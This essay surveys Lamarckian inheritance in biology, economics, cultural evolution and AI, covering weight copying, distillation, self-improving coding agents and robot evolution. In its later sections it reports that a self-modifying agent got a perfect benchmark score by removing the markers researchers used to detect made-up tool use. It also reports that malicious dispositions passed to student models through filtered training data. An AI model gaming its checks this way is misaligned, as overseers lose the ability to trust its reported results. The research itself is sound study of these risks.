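# Lamarckian inheritance as a model of technological evolution and self-improving AI

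## What it means to inherit an acquired trait in biology, economics and culture

In Lamarckian inheritance, individuals pass on to their descendants traits they acquired during their lifetimes. If a blacksmith's children had stronger arms at birth because the blacksmith had spent years at the anvil, that would be Lamarckian inheritance. The name comes from the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who made the idea part of a theory of evolution in 1809. Biologists later gave it up as an account of how animals and plants adapt. Economists and anthropologists adopted it because firms keep what they learn and people teach what they have worked out. The idea is also relevant to artificial intelligence because training a neural network adjusts a large set of numbers, its weights, and anyone who copies the weights copies what the network has learned.

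People usually contrast Lamarckian inheritance with natural selection, in which a population changes because variants with different heritable traits leave different numbers of copies. In the textbook version, the variants arise by random mutation. A herd of antelope gets faster over the generations because slow antelope die young, and an antelope's training makes no difference to its calves. On Lamarck's view, the herd gets faster because calves inherit the effects of their parents' training. Most of what people mean by "Lamarckian" is compatible with selection, although the two accounts are rivals in one respect.

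### Lamarck, Darwin and the genes

The biologist Eva Jablonka describes two driving forces in Lamarck's theory: a built-in trend of living things toward greater complexity, and adaptation to changing environments through the inheritance of acquired characters. The modern use of Lamarck's name refers only to the second. In *Darwinism, Memes, and Creativity*, the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner (2005) quotes the two laws Lamarck gave for it. The first is that an animal's frequent use of an organ strengthens and enlarges it in proportion to the length of use, while disuse weakens it until it disappears. The second is that reproduction passes these gains and losses on to the young, provided that both sexes, or at least the parents, have acquired them.

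Lamarck thought that the environment reshapes animals indirectly, through their habits. A change in the environment changes what animals need, and new needs lead to new activities. Lasting activities become habits, and the habits alter the organs. In his account, the environment still determines the outcome at every step, so the resulting changes are always adaptive.

Biologists dropped the idea that organisms inherit acquired traits because they distinguish an organism's genotype, the genetic instructions it inherits, from its phenotype, the body and behaviour that develop from those instructions. The economist Richard Nelson explains the standard view for readers outside biology in *Recent Evolutionary Theorizing About Economic Change* (1995). Genes influence the phenotype but don't fully determine it. A shortage of food in youth, losing an eye in an accident, or a mother's teaching can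 also affect it. Selection acts on the phenotype, since the whole animal eats or starves, but, culture aside, only the genes pass to the next generation.

August Weismann argued in 1892 that egg and sperm cells form a separate line, which changes in the rest of the body do not affect. Francis Crick made a similar argument about molecules in 1958, proposing that sequence information passes from genes to proteins but not back. Learning alters the connections between nerve cells, and biologists know of no general process that turns such connections into a DNA sequence. Offspring do sometimes inherit chemical marks on DNA, which is called epigenetic inheritance, but this is very different from inheriting a skill. The genetic system lacks write-back, a step that copies what an organism has learned into the material its descendants receive.

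Charles Darwin believed that acquired traits could be inherited. In 1868 he proposed a mechanism, pangenesis, by which changes anywhere in the body could reach the offspring. The 1876 edition of the *Origin of Species* still listed the "inherited effects of the use and disuse of parts" as an important aid to natural selection. Unlike Lamarck, he thought that many variations were not responses to the animal's circumstances and that selection among them was the main force in evolution. The later, gene-based version of his theory excluded acquired inheritance.

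### What selection requires

For natural selection to occur, individuals must differ in their traits, offspring must resemble their parents in those traits, and the traits must affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Traits that help individuals leave more offspring then tend to become more common in the next generation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) notes that the scheme of natural selection leaves open what makes offspring resemble their parents. The resemblance can come from genes or from learning. If young animals learn a way of foraging from their parents, and good foragers raise more young, the good way of foraging spreads by natural selection. The scheme does not require organisms, either. Darwin applied it to words, and held that the survival of the shorter and easier ones is itself natural selection.

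The conditions also don't require variation to come from a particular source. It can come from random mutation or from deliberate improvement, as long as the improvement leaves individuals different from one another.

### Three things that "Lamarckian" can mean

Kronfeldner distinguishes three ideas that people usually conflate when they call a process "Lamarckian": acquired traits are inherited, variation is directed, and all individuals change together in the same way. Each can be true of a system to a greater or lesser degree, but only the third leaves selection with no role.

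An acquired trait can be inherited even if it arose by accident. Suppose a baker accidentally leaves a batch in the oven too long, finds that customers like the dark crust, and teaches it to apprentices who later open their own bakeries. The baker acquired the trait during their own lifetime, and the apprentices inherited it. Nothing directed the accident toward better bread, and bakers throw away most overbaked loaves. If the bakeries with dark crusts prosper and train more apprentices than the others, the crust spreads through the trade by ordinary selection.

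Directed variation means new variants that tend toward improvement because learning or design produced them. When biologists call mutation random, they mean that it is not directed in this sense, not that all mutations are equally likely. Some stretches of DNA mutate more often than others, and radiation raises the rate. Kronfeldner defines directed variation using two forms of a gene, A and a. Let u be the probability that A mutates into a, and v the probability that a mutates back into A. These may well differ, but variation is directed only if u is larger than v *because* a is fitter than A. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin calls such a link coupling, meaning that the factors that produce a variant are related to the factors that later decide whether it survives. Coupling is zero in modern genetics and total in Lamarck's theory, where use and habit always produce the adaptive change. Human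 problem-solving presumably falls somewhere between, since people's ideas are better than chance but often wrong.

All the conditions for natural selection can hold even when variation is directed. Suppose, contrary to the biology, that a few plants in a field respond to drought by growing deeper roots, and that their seeds inherit this trait. The trait is adaptive from the start, but it still has to spread, and it spreads because the deep-rooted plants set more seed than their shallow-rooted neighbours.

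If every plant in the field deepens its roots by the same amount, the population changes without selection, because no plant is better off than another. The geneticist Richard Lewontin called this transformational evolution, in which a system changes because each member changes. He called Darwin's kind variational evolution, in which the proportions of different members change.

Lamarck's theory was transformational. It treated the members of a species as essentially alike, so that animals in the same surroundings would develop the same needs, the same habits and in time the same organs. No variants were wasted, and there were no unfit individuals to eliminate. Kronfeldner concludes that this uniformity is what distinguishes Lamarck's theory, and that a Darwinian can accept directed variation so long as it is not the only source of novelty, or does not affect everyone in the same way. That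 seems right, and it replaces a dispute about labels with something one can check, namely whether all the learners in a population learn the same thing at the same rate, or whether differences between them persist and affect which of them others copy.

### Firms that search

Economists came to the subject through an argument about profit. Textbook theory assumes that firms choose whatever action earns the most. Milton Friedman defended this assumption on evolutionary grounds in 1953. He argued that competition removes firms that fail to maximise profit, so the survivors behave as if they had calculated the most profitable action, whatever their managers believe they are doing. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalls testing this argument in a doctoral thesis with simple models of an evolving industry, and finding that its conclusion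 depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned.

*An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (Nelson and Winter, 1982) models firms that want profit but do not know the best way to get it. Each firm has routines, which are settled ways of producing, pricing and investing. These routines play the role that genes play in an animal, and they persist from one period to the next as long as the firm earns enough. When profits fall too low, the firm searches for a new method, either by trying something close to its present ones or by imitating another firm. It adopts the new method only if it expects it to be more profitable. Profitable firms invest and grow, while unprofitable ones shrink.

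A made-up example shows the two ways such an industry can improve. Firms A and B can each make 100 units a year and sell them at 11 apiece. A's routine costs 8 a unit and B's costs 10, so the industry's average cost is 9. Each firm puts its whole profit into new capacity, which costs 10 for every extra unit. A earns 300 and expands to 130 units, while B earns 100 and expands to 110. The average cost falls to about 8.92, although neither firm has learned anything, because A's routine now accounts for a larger share of output. Suppose instead that B, dissatisfied, searches for a better routine and copies A's. The average cost then falls straight to 8, and the two firms' shares of output stay equal.

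In the full simulations, the two processes interact. High productivity brings profits that make further success more likely, and decline leads to further decline, so a few firms tend to dominate even an industry that began with many equal ones. Nelson and Winter found that this concentration tends to be weaker when firms search by imitating rather than innovating. Imitation reduces the differences between firms that growth would otherwise amplify.

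Evolution among firms differs from biological evolution in several ways. Firms do not have offspring, so growth takes the place of reproduction, and a firm can outlive any number of its own routines. Nelson remarks that the concept of a generation does not apply easily to technologies, firms or institutions. The distinction between genotype and phenotype is also less clear, because a firm can observe what it is doing and rewrite the routine that produced it. New routines arise when a firm is in trouble rather than at random moments, and the firm rejects those that look worse.

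These departures earned the theory its label. The book's abstract describes a view of search that "combines Darwinian and Lamarkian views on evolution", in which firms are subject to their environment but also look for ways to change it. Nelson's later survey gives a more specific reason for the label. In some economic theories, innovation tends toward what suits the circumstances, and what one entity learns may pass to others. In Kronfeldner's terms, this is directed variation combined with the inheritance of acquired traits. Firms still don't change in step, because they search at different times, find different things and grow at different rates. Hodgson and Knudsen argue in *Dismantling Lamarckism* that the label is misleading even so. Nelson keeps some chance in his definition of an evolutionary process, so a builder who revises a tentative plan as the rooms go up may be taking part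 in one, but a builder who carries out a finished blueprint is not.

### Guided variation and biased copying

Students of culture have a tidier model. Boyd and Richerson (1985), in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, gave the name guided variation to cultural change in which people improve what they learned from others and then teach the improved version. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, describes it as the cultural equivalent of Lamarckian inheritance. Its simplest form is a weighted average:

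X′ = aX + (1 − a)H

Here X is the average value of some practice in the teachers' generation, H is the value that individual learning pulls people toward, and X′ is the average that the next generation will teach. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of tradition. If a is 1, people repeat their teachers exactly and nothing changes, while if a is 0, everyone arrives at H unaided.

Suppose the many workshops in a trade all teach apprentices a method that yields 100 sound castings a week, when the best possible method would yield 200. If each generation tinkers and closes 30% of the gap between the method it learned and the best one, then a is 0.7, and the first generation reaches 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 200 = 130. The next starts at 130, closes 21 of the remaining 70 and reaches 151. The one after that reaches about 166. After ten generations, the remaining gap is 100 × 0.7¹⁰, or a little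 under 3.

The workshops in this story improve in step. None has closed or taken a rival's customers, and each could have the same number of apprentices. The Price equation is an identity that splits the change in an average into selection and transmission, and here the selection part would be zero. Continued improvement still depends on inheritance. If the masters kept teaching the old method regardless of what they discovered, each generation would start again at 100, work its way up to 130 and retire, and the trade would never get past 130.

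But the formula does not require H to be good. Morin, making a different point, describes a faulty photocopier that makes every copy slightly darker than the original. If each copy is fed back in, the sheet eventually turns entirely black, after which the machine copies it perfectly. The arithmetic is the same as for the workshops, with black in place of the best method. Guided variation moves a practice toward whatever learners' judgement favours, so it improves the practice only if they favour something worth having.

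In biased copying, by contrast, people choose what or whom to copy but don't alter what they learn. With direct bias they prefer certain practices for their own sake, and with indirect bias, as the simulation tutorial *Model 4* explains, they prefer to copy certain people, such as the successful or the old. Both are forms of cultural selection, and both need variety that already exists. If every workshop makes 100 castings, an apprentice who copies the best workshop will also make 100. If one workshop has found by chance a way to make 130, the whole trade can reach 130 by copying it, but output then stays there until somebody does something new.

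The standard formula for direct bias shows this dependence on variety. Let p be the share of people who follow the better practice and B the strength of the preference for it. In each round, p grows by B × p × (1 − p). With B at 0.3, a practice that 1% of people follow gains about 0.3 percentage points, one that 50% follow gains 7.5, and one that 99% follow gains about 0.3. If nobody or everybody follows the practice, p does not change. Plotted over time, p forms an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a slow finish. Individual learning produces a curve that is steepest at the start. If 30% of those who still lack a practice work it out for themselves each year, the share who have it reaches 30% after one year, 51% after two and 66% after three.

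Henrich (2001), in *Cultural Transmission and the Diffusion of Innovations*, used this difference as a test. Studies of how innovations spread have repeatedly found S-shaped adoption curves, which individual learning alone never produces in Henrich's analysis. Henrich concluded that biased copying is the predominant force in behavioural change. This is good evidence against the view that people each evaluate a new practice independently. It is less informative about guided variation as a source of improvements, because an adoption curve tracks a practice that somebody has already invented. Individual learning may well produce the inventions that copying then spreads.

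Morin doubts that learning from others and improving on one's own are so separate. Guided variation treats them as successive steps, but in Morin's view the same mental processes do both. Memory, for example, can keep a legend intact for centuries if the story suits the way people think, but will badly distort it if it does not.

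## Whether the description fits firms, habits and AI models

Hodgson and Knudsen object to calling it Lamarckian when people learn from one another, or when firms revise their routines and copy their rivals'. They do not deny that this happens, but they argue that something can pass from one individual to another without being inherited. In a later exchange with a critic, they gave the example of a dog that catches fleas and passes some to a second dog. The second dog now has something that the first acquired during its life, yet no biologist would regard this as evidence for Lamarck. Colds and laughter spread in a similar way. A definition of Lamarckian inheritance that includes such cases needs a further condition to exclude them.

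### From fleas to habits

Hodgson and Knudsen adopt a condition from the philosopher David Hull, who argued that the term "Lamarckian" makes sense only where one can tell genotype from phenotype. Fleas and colds affect a dog's body but not its genes, whereas Lamarckian inheritance would require changes in the body to alter the genes. For use outside biology, Hodgson and Knudsen replace genotype and phenotype with replicator and interactor. A replicator is program-like information that can hold solutions to problems and guide development. An interactor is the entity that carries this information and meets the environment. Zebras, for example, are interactors, and when predators and disease kill some of them, the mix of zebra genes changes. In an economy, the firm is the interactor and its routines are replicators.

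Copying a replicator must also meet three conditions, which Hodgson and Knudsen take from several earlier writers. The original must help to cause the copy, the two must be alike in the relevant respects, and the information that makes them alike must come from the original. Contagious laughter fails the last condition, since the people who catch it already knew how to laugh. A fashion in clothes can meet it if the people who adopt the fashion acquire a lasting new taste.

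To show what Lamarckian inheritance would involve, they imagine a planet where giraffes' necks grow longer each generation. Visiting social scientists report that each calf begins where its parents left off. Biologists back on Earth point out that a calf with a neck as long as its mother's would not fit in the womb. The calf must instead inherit a stronger tendency to grow a long neck, which takes two steps. First, growing a long neck must strengthen the parent's instructions for growing one, a step called write-back. Then the parent must pass the strengthened instructions on. Write-back is the difficult step because something has to find the genes responsible for the neck and change only those. A mistake might produce a shorter neck or larger feet. Nature would have to behave, in their words, "like an expert computer software redesigner".

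Ideas do badly on this test. If an idea is a replicator, telling it to someone copies the replicator without involving any acquired trait of an interactor. If it is a feature of the person who holds it, its spread is contagion. Habits fit better, as when someone learning a language imitates a teacher, makes mistakes and repeats the corrected phrases until they come without thought. The learner's behaviour has changed their habits, so an interactor has altered its own replicator. Hodgson and Knudsen accept that this link is Lamarckian.

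They object that the link contributes nothing to inheritance. The baker in the previous section finds that customers like a dark crust. An apprentice copies what the baker does at the oven, and would copy the same thing whether the dark crust was already the baker's habit or was being tried for the first time. The change in the baker's habits is a "causal cul-de-sac" because it only helps the baker repeat the behaviour. In biology, cells copy genes directly, so a change written into a giraffe's genes would reach the calf. Routines have the same problem as habits, because much of a routine consists of the habits of the people who carry it out. Hodgson, in *Social Evolution is Lamarckian*, therefore calls the label misleading rather than strictly wrong, and complains that critics have mistaken this for a flat denial.

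The cul-de-sac argument works for a single act of copying but less well for a chain of them. An apprentice who bakes one dark loaf and forgets about it will have nothing to show apprentices ten years later. A habit preserves the behaviour over those years, so each later act of copying depends on an earlier learner having formed one.

### Why selection would still be necessary

Animals acquire damage as well as improvements. An old giraffe may have a long neck, but it also has stiff joints and failing eyesight. If write-back recorded everything, its calves would inherit all three. A Lamarckian species would need a filter that recorded useful changes and ignored injuries, and Hodgson and Knudsen argue that only natural selection could have produced one. Lamarck's law of use and disuse has the same gap. It relies on exercise strengthening muscles rather than wearing them out, but that response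 is itself an inherited trait that needs explaining.

Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *Why We Need a Generalized Darwinism*, extend the point to deliberate invention, which explains where new variants come from but not why some last longer or spread further than others. Any explanation of that will involve selection in a broad sense. They add that when a human breeder does the selecting, the breeder's preferences also have an evolutionary history, and the results still have to survive in the world.

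Tang (2017), in *Toward Generalized Evolutionism*, finds this reply evasive. Natural selection may have produced the breeder, but that does not make the breeder's choices a minor part of natural selection. Powerful people can keep a harmful institution going for a long time. Tang seems right about this, at least for particular lineages. Knowing that a baker's sense of taste evolved barely helps predict which loaves the baker will keep making. But Hodgson and Knudsen's narrower claim still holds, since Tang also thinks that something has to do the selecting.

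### Objections to the test

Nelson (2007) published a comment on *Dismantling Lamarckism* in the same journal, and Hodgson and Knudsen (2007) replied in that issue with *Evolutionary theorizing beyond Lamarckism*. Nelson had already made a broader objection to this way of arguing in *Evolutionary Social Science and Universal Darwinism* (2005), which distinguishes two ways of applying Darwin's ideas to culture. In the narrow version, researchers expect to find close counterparts of biological mechanisms. In the broad version, change need only come about through variation and selective retention, and the details are left to each field.

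Nelson accepts the broad version but objects to pressing social scientists, many of whom arrived at evolutionary theories through their own data, to use terms like "replicator" and "interactor". In science, technology and business, people consciously try to improve things and largely agree on what counts as an improvement. Darwin knew nothing about genes and left the mechanism of inheritance open, and Nelson thinks students of culture should be equally open about theirs. They could then study how a firm passes on what it has learned without first identifying an equivalent of genes.

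Tang argues that the pairing of replicator and interactor does not even fit biology. Young beavers inherit a dam, although no beaver carries the dam inside it and nothing has replicated it. Prions, which are misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold, can transmit a disease without copying any DNA. Tang also accuses Hodgson and Knudsen of defining Lamarckian processes narrowly and Darwinian ones broadly. This seems fair, because they count the indirect copying of habits as inheritance when they ask whether society is Darwinian, but cite the same indirectness as a reason not to use the word "Lamarckian".

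Tang distinguishes Darwin's theory, in which variants arise before selection, from Lamarck's, in which they arise after it, as they do when people invent a solution to a problem they already have. This distinction identifies directed variation, which Kronfeldner treats separately from the inheritance of acquired traits, but it does not establish whether anyone inherits the solution. Hodgson and Knudsen's two steps are still useful for establishing that, even to someone who doubts that every evolving system must have replicators. The steps are to ask whether experience changed something that descendants receive, and whether the descendants received it in its changed form.

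### Three ways in which AI systems pass on learning

In *Artificial Life* (1991), the physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin predicted that artificial organisms would probably emerge within fifty to a hundred years. They expected these organisms to have at least partial conscious control over their own reproduction, which would give their evolution a Lamarckian component and make it extremely fast. AI developers now have at least three ways of passing on what a system has learned.

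The simplest method is to copy a model's weights and train the copy further. After each attempt at a task, a training algorithm calculates how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger, then moves every weight in the direction that reduces the error. For example, a network with a single weight, w, might predict w times its input. If w is 2, the input is 3 and the right answer is 9, the network predicts 6. If the error is defined as half the square of the difference, its slope with respect to w is (6 − 9) × 3 = −9. With a step size of 0.05, w rises by 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 to 2.45, and the prediction improves to 7.35.

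Anyone who copies that number gets a network that predicts 7.35 without having seen the example. One more step raises the copy's prediction to about 8.09. The copied network begins where the original left off, which the calf on the imaginary planet could not do with its mother. The algorithm also does much of what Hodgson and Knudsen thought nature could not do, by working out which of a very large number of instructions to change and by how much. It does this imperfectly, and training a model on one task can damage its performance on another, damage that any copy inherits.

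A second method, distillation, trains a new model on an older model's outputs. The older model, or teacher, answers many questions, and engineers adjust the weights of the new model, or student, until it gives similar answers. This resembles the apprentice watching the baker, because the student never receives the teacher's weights. It can also reproduce Hodgson and Knudsen's cul-de-sac. An engineer can instruct the teacher to answer in a certain style and train the student on the answers without the instruction. The student then has the style as a lasting disposition, although the teacher's weights never changed.

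A third method changes the software around the model and leaves its weights alone. An AI agent consists of a language model and code that gives it tools, manages its instructions and determines how it approaches a task. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in a 2025 paper of that name, is a coding agent that rewrites this code. The system starts with one agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round, it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. A language model reads the record of the parent's attempts at programming tasks and proposes an improvement. The parent then makes the change in a copy of its own code, and the system tests the resulting child. Children that can still edit code join the archive.

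Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The underlying language model stayed the same, so the gains came from changes to the agent's code, such as better tools for editing files. This is probably the neatest example of Hodgson and Knudsen's two steps. The agent's experience leads to a change in its instructions, and its child runs on the changed instructions. The experiment also supports Hodgson and Knudsen's claim about selection. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that the system always built on the latest agent, it did much worse. Many of the self-edits were not improvements, and the archive let the system build on earlier agents instead.

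### Weights as genotype and as phenotype

Whether a trained model passes the test depends on what counts as the replicator. On one reading, the weights are the replicator and the running model, with its behaviour, is the interactor. Training changes the weights, and copying them passes the change on directly, without imitation. AI models would then have the direct transmission of acquired changes that Hodgson and Knudsen could not find in human habits.

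A follower of Hull might object that training edits the replicator, so the copy inherits an altered genotype rather than an acquired trait. The objection has some force when a model learns from text that people wrote, because the examples that change its weights did not come from its own behaviour. It is weaker for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem several times, a checker marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In that case the model's behaviour comes first and then changes the weights that produced it, much as a giraffe's stretching was supposed to change what its offspring inherited.

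Even on this reading, models do not pass on everything they learn. During a long conversation, a model may work out why a customer's invoices keep failing, and use the answer until the conversation ends. But its weights have not changed, so every copy of the model still starts out knowing nothing about the invoices. An animal can likewise learn a great deal without altering its genes. For the model's answer to be passed on, somebody has to write it into the weights, perhaps by training the model on a transcript of the conversation.

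The other reading treats the training recipe as the genotype. The recipe consists of the network's design, the training data and the code that runs the training, and the weights develop from it much as a body develops from genes. A model trained from scratch starts with random weights, so nothing that an older model learned will reach it except through the recipe. Distillation puts what the older model learned into the data. An older model can also put it into the code, by improving the programs that train its successor. In *Instrumental succession*, Estep (2026) reports that by May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a few percent before the launch of its programming tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. Much of that code presumably has nothing to do with training, but a model can clearly pass on what it has learned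 in this way.

Estep also compares the first stage of training to Lamarckian inheritance, because the words and phrases that people use often become part of the model's structure. People do acquire these habits of speech during their lifetimes, but Hodgson and Knudsen require inheritance to pass from one genotype to another of the same kind, and habits of speech are not the same kind of thing as a network's weights. The comparison works better between one model and the next, as when the training text includes answers from earlier models.

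The two readings are compatible. Hodgson and Knudsen treat habits as phenotypes in biology and as replicators in society. Which reading applies to a new AI model depends on what it started from. A model that started from trained weights inherited what was learned in that training, while one that started from random numbers inherited only what was in the data and the code. A company may do both, training a base model from scratch and then making many copies of it for further training.

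### Evidence from model families

Hugging Face is a website where developers publish models for others to download and adapt. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg examined 1.86 million models there and drew family trees linking adapted models to the ones they came from. Models in the same family resembled one another more than unrelated models did. But models adapted from the same parent tended to resemble each other more than they resembled the parent.

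Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern, with siblings differing more from each other than from their parent. If a parent has 100 yes-or-no traits and each child changes 10 of them at random, each child differs from the parent in 10 traits, but two children will usually differ from each other in about 18, because they rarely change the same ones. If instead the children's developers want similar things, the two might share 8 changes and have 2 more each. They would still differ from the parent in 10 traits, but from each other in only 4. Laufer and colleagues concluded that mutations in these families are fast and directed. For example, models drifted from supporting many languages toward English only, and from restrictive licences toward permissive ones, often in breach of the parent's terms.

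This is good evidence of directed variation in real lineages. It is weaker evidence that models inherit learned skills, because the study relied on published descriptions of the models, such as their licences and languages, and did not test what the models could do. A model's licence, for example, is chosen by its developer rather than acquired through training.

Alex Cloud and colleagues tested the inheritance of learned dispositions more directly in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering out anything that was not a number, they trained a student on the sequences. The student started as the same model as the teacher, but without the instruction about owls. The training raised how often it named the owl as its favourite animal from about 12% of the time to more than 60%. Students trained on numbers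 from a model that further training had made malicious sometimes recommended crime or violence in answer to ordinary questions, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for why a shared base model matters. Suppose teacher and student began with the same weights, and let d be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the student's. Let J be the table of numbers showing how each output responds to each weight. The teacher's and student's outputs then differ by roughly Jd. One small training step toward the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size. Multiplying this movement by d, to see how far it goes in the teacher's direction, gives η|Jd|². This cannot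 be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. The proof assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, so it does not strictly cover the owl-loving teacher, which had only received an instruction.

This counts as copying under Hodgson and Knudsen's conditions because the teacher causes the student's new disposition, the two dispositions are alike, and the information comes from the teacher. The trait passes mainly between closely related models, whereas fleas will jump to any dog. The student inherits the trait whether or not anyone wanted it to, and in these experiments the people who chose the training data could not see the trait in it.

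## How inherited learning changes the speed and direction of adaptation

When descendants start from what their parents learned, a population can adapt without waiting for its few well-adapted members to multiply. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much time this saves after a sudden change in the environment, and what happens when the learning has the wrong target.

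### Two lineages after a change

In this model, each individual takes one of two actions, and only one of the actions succeeds in any generation. Suppose, for example, that birds nest either in a valley or on a ridge, and that drought kills every chick on the ridge in dry years while floods kill every chick in the valley in wet ones. All the birds face the same weather, so a lineage that always nests in the valley dies out in the first wet year. In the long run, a lineage grows fastest if the share of its nests in the valley equals the share of years that are dry, so if 60% of years are dry, 60% of its nests should be in the valley.

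Growth regret is the growth a lineage loses by behaving in any other way. If p is the probability of a dry year and f is the share of birds that nest in the valley, then

regret = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

with natural logarithms. Regret is zero when f equals p. Close to that point it rises with the square of the error, so doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss. In Lo and Zhao's example, p moves permanently from 0.40 to 0.60. A lineage that keeps 40% of its nests in the valley then has a regret of about 0.081, which means that it grows about 8% less per generation than it could.

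One bird in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already behaves in the new way, and the rest belong to a lineage that behaves in the old way. Under selection alone, neither lineage changes its behaviour. Each dry year multiplies the ratio of adapted birds to the others by 1.5, and each wet year multiplies it by two-thirds. Dry years are now more common, so the ratio grows by about 8% per generation on average. At that rate, the adapted birds need about 114 generations to become as numerous as the others, and for most of that time the population's average behaviour hardly changes. Lo and Zhao call this delay the seed penalty. If the adapted birds were ten times rarer, it would last about 28 generations longer. If there were none, selection could not produce any, because the model leaves out mutation.

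With inherited learning, each generation of the old lineage closes a fraction λ of the gap between its behaviour and the best behaviour, and passes on the result. This is the guided variation formula with λ in place of 1 − a, where λ combines how much individuals learn with how faithfully they transmit it. If λ is 0.10, the share of valley nests rises from 0.40 to 0.42 in one generation and to 0.438 in the next, whether or not the population contains any adapted birds. Regret falls to 1% of its initial level in about 22 generations, compared with about 145 for selection alone.

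The long-run rates differ much less than these times do. Let Δ be the regret of the old behaviour, here 0.081. Selection alone eventually reduces regret at a rate of 2Δ per generation, and inherited learning reduces it at a rate of −2 log(1 − λ). In the example, these rates are 0.162 and 0.211, so regret falls by about 15% per generation with selection alone and 19% with inherited learning. Reducing regret further, from 1% to 0.1%, takes another 15 generations with selection alone and 11 with inherited learning. Most of the difference between 145 and 22 generations therefore comes from the seed penalty.

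In the long run, a population that learns adapts faster than one that doesn't only if λ is greater than 1 − e^(−Δ), which is about 0.078 here. Below that threshold it adapts more slowly, because the learners improve enough to reduce the adapted lineage's advantage and stop it displacing them, but take a long time to finish improving. With λ at 0.01, regret takes 223 generations to fall to 1%. The threshold applies only to the long run, so with λ at 0.05 the learning population would still reach 1% sooner, in about 45 generations, because selection takes so long to get started.

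### Searching among variants

In Lo and Zhao's third mechanism, agent-directed evolution, the old lineage also produces variants of its behaviour in each generation. An outside evaluator picks the best one, and learning then improves it further. Each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, up to a limit that is lower for harder problems. If the limit is one half and each generation has only one variant, regret falls to 1% in 6.2 generations.

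This is weaker evidence for the value of search than it seems. With only one variant, the evaluator has nothing to choose between, so the gain comes from assuming that every variant moves in the right direction. The variant closes a quarter of the gap on average, and learning closes a tenth of what remains, so the lineage closes about a third of the gap per generation instead of a tenth. Choosing among ten variants reduces the time from 6.2 generations to 3.9. If each variant takes a twentieth of the resources that a generation of learning does, producing five variants uses the fewest resources in this example.

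### Learning toward the wrong target

If the best behaviour is 0.60 but the evaluator's target is 0.55, the learners converge on 0.55 as fast as they would have converged on 0.60. Producing more variants only gets them there sooner. They improve steadily by the evaluator's measure, but their true regret stops falling at about 0.005. Lo and Zhao cite the Darwin Gödel Machine as a practical case of a flawed measure. One of its agents got a perfect score by removing the markers that researchers used to detect made-up tool use.

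Selection still favours the birds at 0.60, but only slightly. It removes the remaining regret at a rate of 2 × [0.6 log(0.60/0.55) + 0.4 log(0.40/0.45)], or about 0.010 per generation, compared with 0.162 in the first example. If one bird in 10,000 was adapted at the start, that lineage would need roughly 1,800 generations to catch up. Smaller errors do less harm, but selection takes longer to correct them. A target of 0.50 would leave about four times as much regret as one of 0.55, and selection would correct it about four times as fast.

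Even this slow correction depends on one lineage keeping the right behaviour and never learning from the evaluator. If every lineage learned from the same faulty evaluator, they would all end up at 0.55, and selection would have no differences to act on. Developers who train all their models against the same flawed test would have a similar problem.

### Robots that inherit their parents' controllers

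Lo and Zhao assume that what a parent learned will suit its offspring. Researchers who evolve simulated robots have tested when that is true. The computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman ran an early experiment of a similar kind with about a million small programs. Kevin Kelly reports in *Out of Control* that the programs found solutions almost twice as good when they could pass on improvements made during their lifetimes. These improvements were easy to pass on because each program's "body" was a copy of its "genes".

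In *Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles* (2023), Luo, Miras and colleagues evolved robots built from up to ten blocks and hinges to visit a series of target points. Each new robot inherited a body and the weights of its controller, the network that moves its hinges. It then had 280 trials to improve the weights, and selection acted on its performance afterwards. In one version of the experiment, robots passed on the weights they had learned, and in the other, they passed on the weights they had been born with.

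After 30 generations, average fitness was about 25% higher with write-back than without it. The write-back populations had matched the others' final level by about generation 14. Their newborns also performed better before any learning, so offspring inherited some skill as well as a good starting point for learning. But bodies became alike faster with write-back. Luo and colleagues warned that this loss of variety could be harmful if conditions changed, though they did not test changing conditions.

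Eiben and colleagues (2024), in *Lamarckian Inheritance Improves Robot Evolution in Dynamic Environments*, found that robots evolved more successfully when learned traits were written back into the genome, even when the environment changed. Earlier work outside robotics had often found the opposite. To try to explain the conflict, de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026), in *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments*, separated two properties of an environmental change: whether it requires conflicting behaviour and whether the robot can detect it.

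They evolved soft robots made of small squares that stretch and contract. On rough ground, write-back helped no matter how much the terrain changed between generations, since a way of walking that works on one set of bumps mostly works on another. They then put the robots on flat ground and reversed the direction of travel every generation. In this test, write-back did worse than inheriting unlearned weights, because each robot inherited weights trained for the opposite direction.

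Adding a single sensor that showed the right direction reversed the result again. The combination of write-back and reinforcement learning went from worst of the four systems tested to best. Robots without write-back gained nothing from the sensor, probably because each robot experienced only one direction in its lifetime and so could not learn what the sensor was for. Write-back let a lineage accumulate learning from both directions.

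A new body can also make an inherited controller less useful. In *Limits of Lamarckian Evolution Under Pressure of Morphological Novelty*, Muff, Miras and Eiben (2026) compared robots selected only for distance travelled with robots also selected for unusual bodies. Write-back gave a significant advantage in the first case (p = 0.039) but not in the second (p = 0.136). The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if write-back had no effect.

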